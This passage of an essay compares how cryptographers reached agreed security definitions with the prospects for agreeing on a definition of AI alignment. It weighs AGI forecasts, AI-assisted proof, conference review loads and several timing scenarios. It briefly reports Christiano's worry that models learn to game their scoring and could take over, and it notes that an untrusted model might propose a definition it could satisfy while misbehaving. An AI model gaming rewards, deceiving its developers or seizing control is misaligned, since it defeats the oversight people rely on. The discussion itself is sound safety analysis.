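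A third objection was that the analogy fails because metaethics has no theory that has survived years of attack. Dai answered that he meant only that people in both fields are overconfident by default. This weaker claim leaves out the fact that anyone could check an attack, which helped cryptographers agree. If alignment researchers must settle what human values are before they can define alignment, agreement may take them far longer than it took cryptographers.

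Alignment researchers may be able to agree on a definition without settling most questions about values. They could define what it means for a system to let people correct it, or to hide a goal from them, much as Goldwasser and Micali defined security without deciding which facts were worth hiding. Such a definition would leave out much of what people want from alignment.

### What the forecasts allow

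Even six years is longer than many current forecasts allow. Digg reported on 25 November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. By "minimal AGI" he means, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years.

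Christiano has also become more worried. Forbes Australia quotes him telling an audience in Toronto in November that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. If he is right about the timing, alignment researchers have about half as long as cryptographers took to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to their first definition.

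In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI systems to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The eighteen years between the definition of authenticated encryption and TLS 1.3 fit this view well.

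Kapoor and colleagues give no date for AGI. If they are right, there may be more time before AI transforms the economy, but not necessarily before a dangerous system exists. A takeover of the kind Christiano fears might need only a few very capable systems, which could be inside the companies that built them.

Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress, which is a reason not to count on extra time. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that what they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months. If the same correction applied to longer forecasts, which his comparison can't establish, Hassabis's forecast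 of AGI in two to three years would become two to nine years, or between about 2028 and 2035. A definition in 2032 could therefore come before or after AGI.

### Whether AI shortens the wait

One reader of *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* suspected that such warnings fail to persuade because people expect AI systems to solve alignment, including the philosophy. AI's record in mathematics makes this expectation understandable. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other major results. Uriel Feige, co-inventor of an identification scheme that the US Army tried to keep secret in 1987, writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that work done almost entirely by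 AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at the main theory conferences.

But Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so for 167 years mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove. Alignment researchers don't have such an exact statement of their problem. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the new results.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The results are preliminary, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

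Choosing a definition is open-ended. A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition expresses what people want. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that anyone can verify a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code. For subtler results, he says, a formal proof helps, but its value depends heavily on the theorem's wording.

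But a computer can check much of the work around a definition. Bellare, Desai and colleagues compared six definitions of public-key encryption with 30 theorems, one for each ordered pair, and Rackoff objected to the 1995 definition of key exchange with a single counterexample.

AI systems that prove hard theorems could plausibly do all this in days. Researchers would quickly learn whether a proposed definition was empty, impossible to meet, or weaker than a competing one. An AI system asked to compare the versions of chosen-ciphertext security in use before 2009 might have found almost at once that the differences between them mattered.

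AI systems can also draft definitions, but somebody still has to judge the drafts. In reply to the claim that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the work people had already put into learning how to recognise a good cipher, such as discovering the attacks it had to withstand. If alignment is similar, most of the work would remain even if AI systems drafted many definitions. Developers would also need to be careful about definitions from a model they don't yet trust, since it might propose one it could meet while misbehaving.

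Persuading people takes time too. Rogaway told Con Diaz that he and Bellare often spent hundreds of hours rewriting parts of their papers, and argued over notation, terms and definitions from one draft to the next. He thinks their ideas went against the field's habits and had no chance unless they wrote them up very well. AI can speed up the writing, but each reader still has to decide whether a new definition is worth adopting.

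### More papers for the same readers

Readers are already short of time. Submissions to STOC, the conference that published the first definition of encryption in 1982, have roughly doubled in a year. STOC's public list shows 1,665 for 2027, and its *Explaining the New Policies* gives "~800" for the two previous editions. That figure must be for each edition, because the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 after seeing increases of 50 and 66 per cent at two similar conferences.

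The organisers are worried that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. They adopted several rules as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Papers carry their authors' names and are public from the start.
- An author has to explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, within limits, and have to say how.

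STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk.

These rules could help a new definition reach readers sooner. Conferences rejected the zero-knowledge paper several times before 1985, and under the new rules anyone could have read it from its first submission. But the video shows only whether the authors understand their own work, not whether other people will find a definition useful.

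The programme committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, each member would read about 50, although outside reviewers will take some of these. Busy reviewers can easily see the value of a proof that settles a famous problem, but a new definition has no track record to help them judge it, and AI makes competing definitions easy to write. Alignment venues could face the same difficulty, with fewer experienced referees.

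### Scenarios

The dates below follow from the assumptions beside them and are not forecasts.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow definition | Researchers agree on a single property, such as not hiding a goal from an auditor who can see the model's weights. They also agree on an adversary model, and AI does most of the proofs and finds most of the counterexamples. | 2027 to 2030 |
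| Cryptography's pace | 2026 resembles 1976. AI speeds up proofs but doesn't help people to notice problems or agree on definitions. | First lasting definition around 2032, a broader set around 2050 |
| Rival definitions | AI makes definitions cheap to write and test, but groups that fear different failures keep their own. | Many definitions by 2030, agreement in the 2040s or never |
| Powerful AI comes first | Legg's and Christiano's forecasts are about right, and no definition arrives early. | Developers make the main decisions by 2029, using tests and procedures |
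| No need for a cryptographic definition | The world resembles Irving's Basinland, where nothing works against the developers and approximate methods are good enough. | Progress depends on measuring training, not on agreeing a worst-case definition |

Differential privacy is the best precedent for the narrow definition, and it took three years to get from attack to definition. Its designers already shared a way of writing definitions. Alignment researchers mostly lack one, and they would also have to express "hiding a goal" mathematically.

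The dates in the scenario of rival definitions come from the two groups of researchers who studied protocols separately for almost twenty years. Both groups agreed that an eavesdropper shouldn't be able to read a message. But in alignment, people who worry about misinformation and people who worry about takeover disagree about what the problem is, so a theorem connecting their definitions might not satisfy either group.

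More than one of these scenarios could come true. Researchers might agree on a narrow definition in 2028 and still argue about broader ones for decades. Companies might adopt the narrow definition with limits so loose that meeting them means little, as Apple and the Census Bureau arguably did with differential privacy. And if powerful AI comes first, developers will base the decisions they make by 2029 on whatever tests they have by then.
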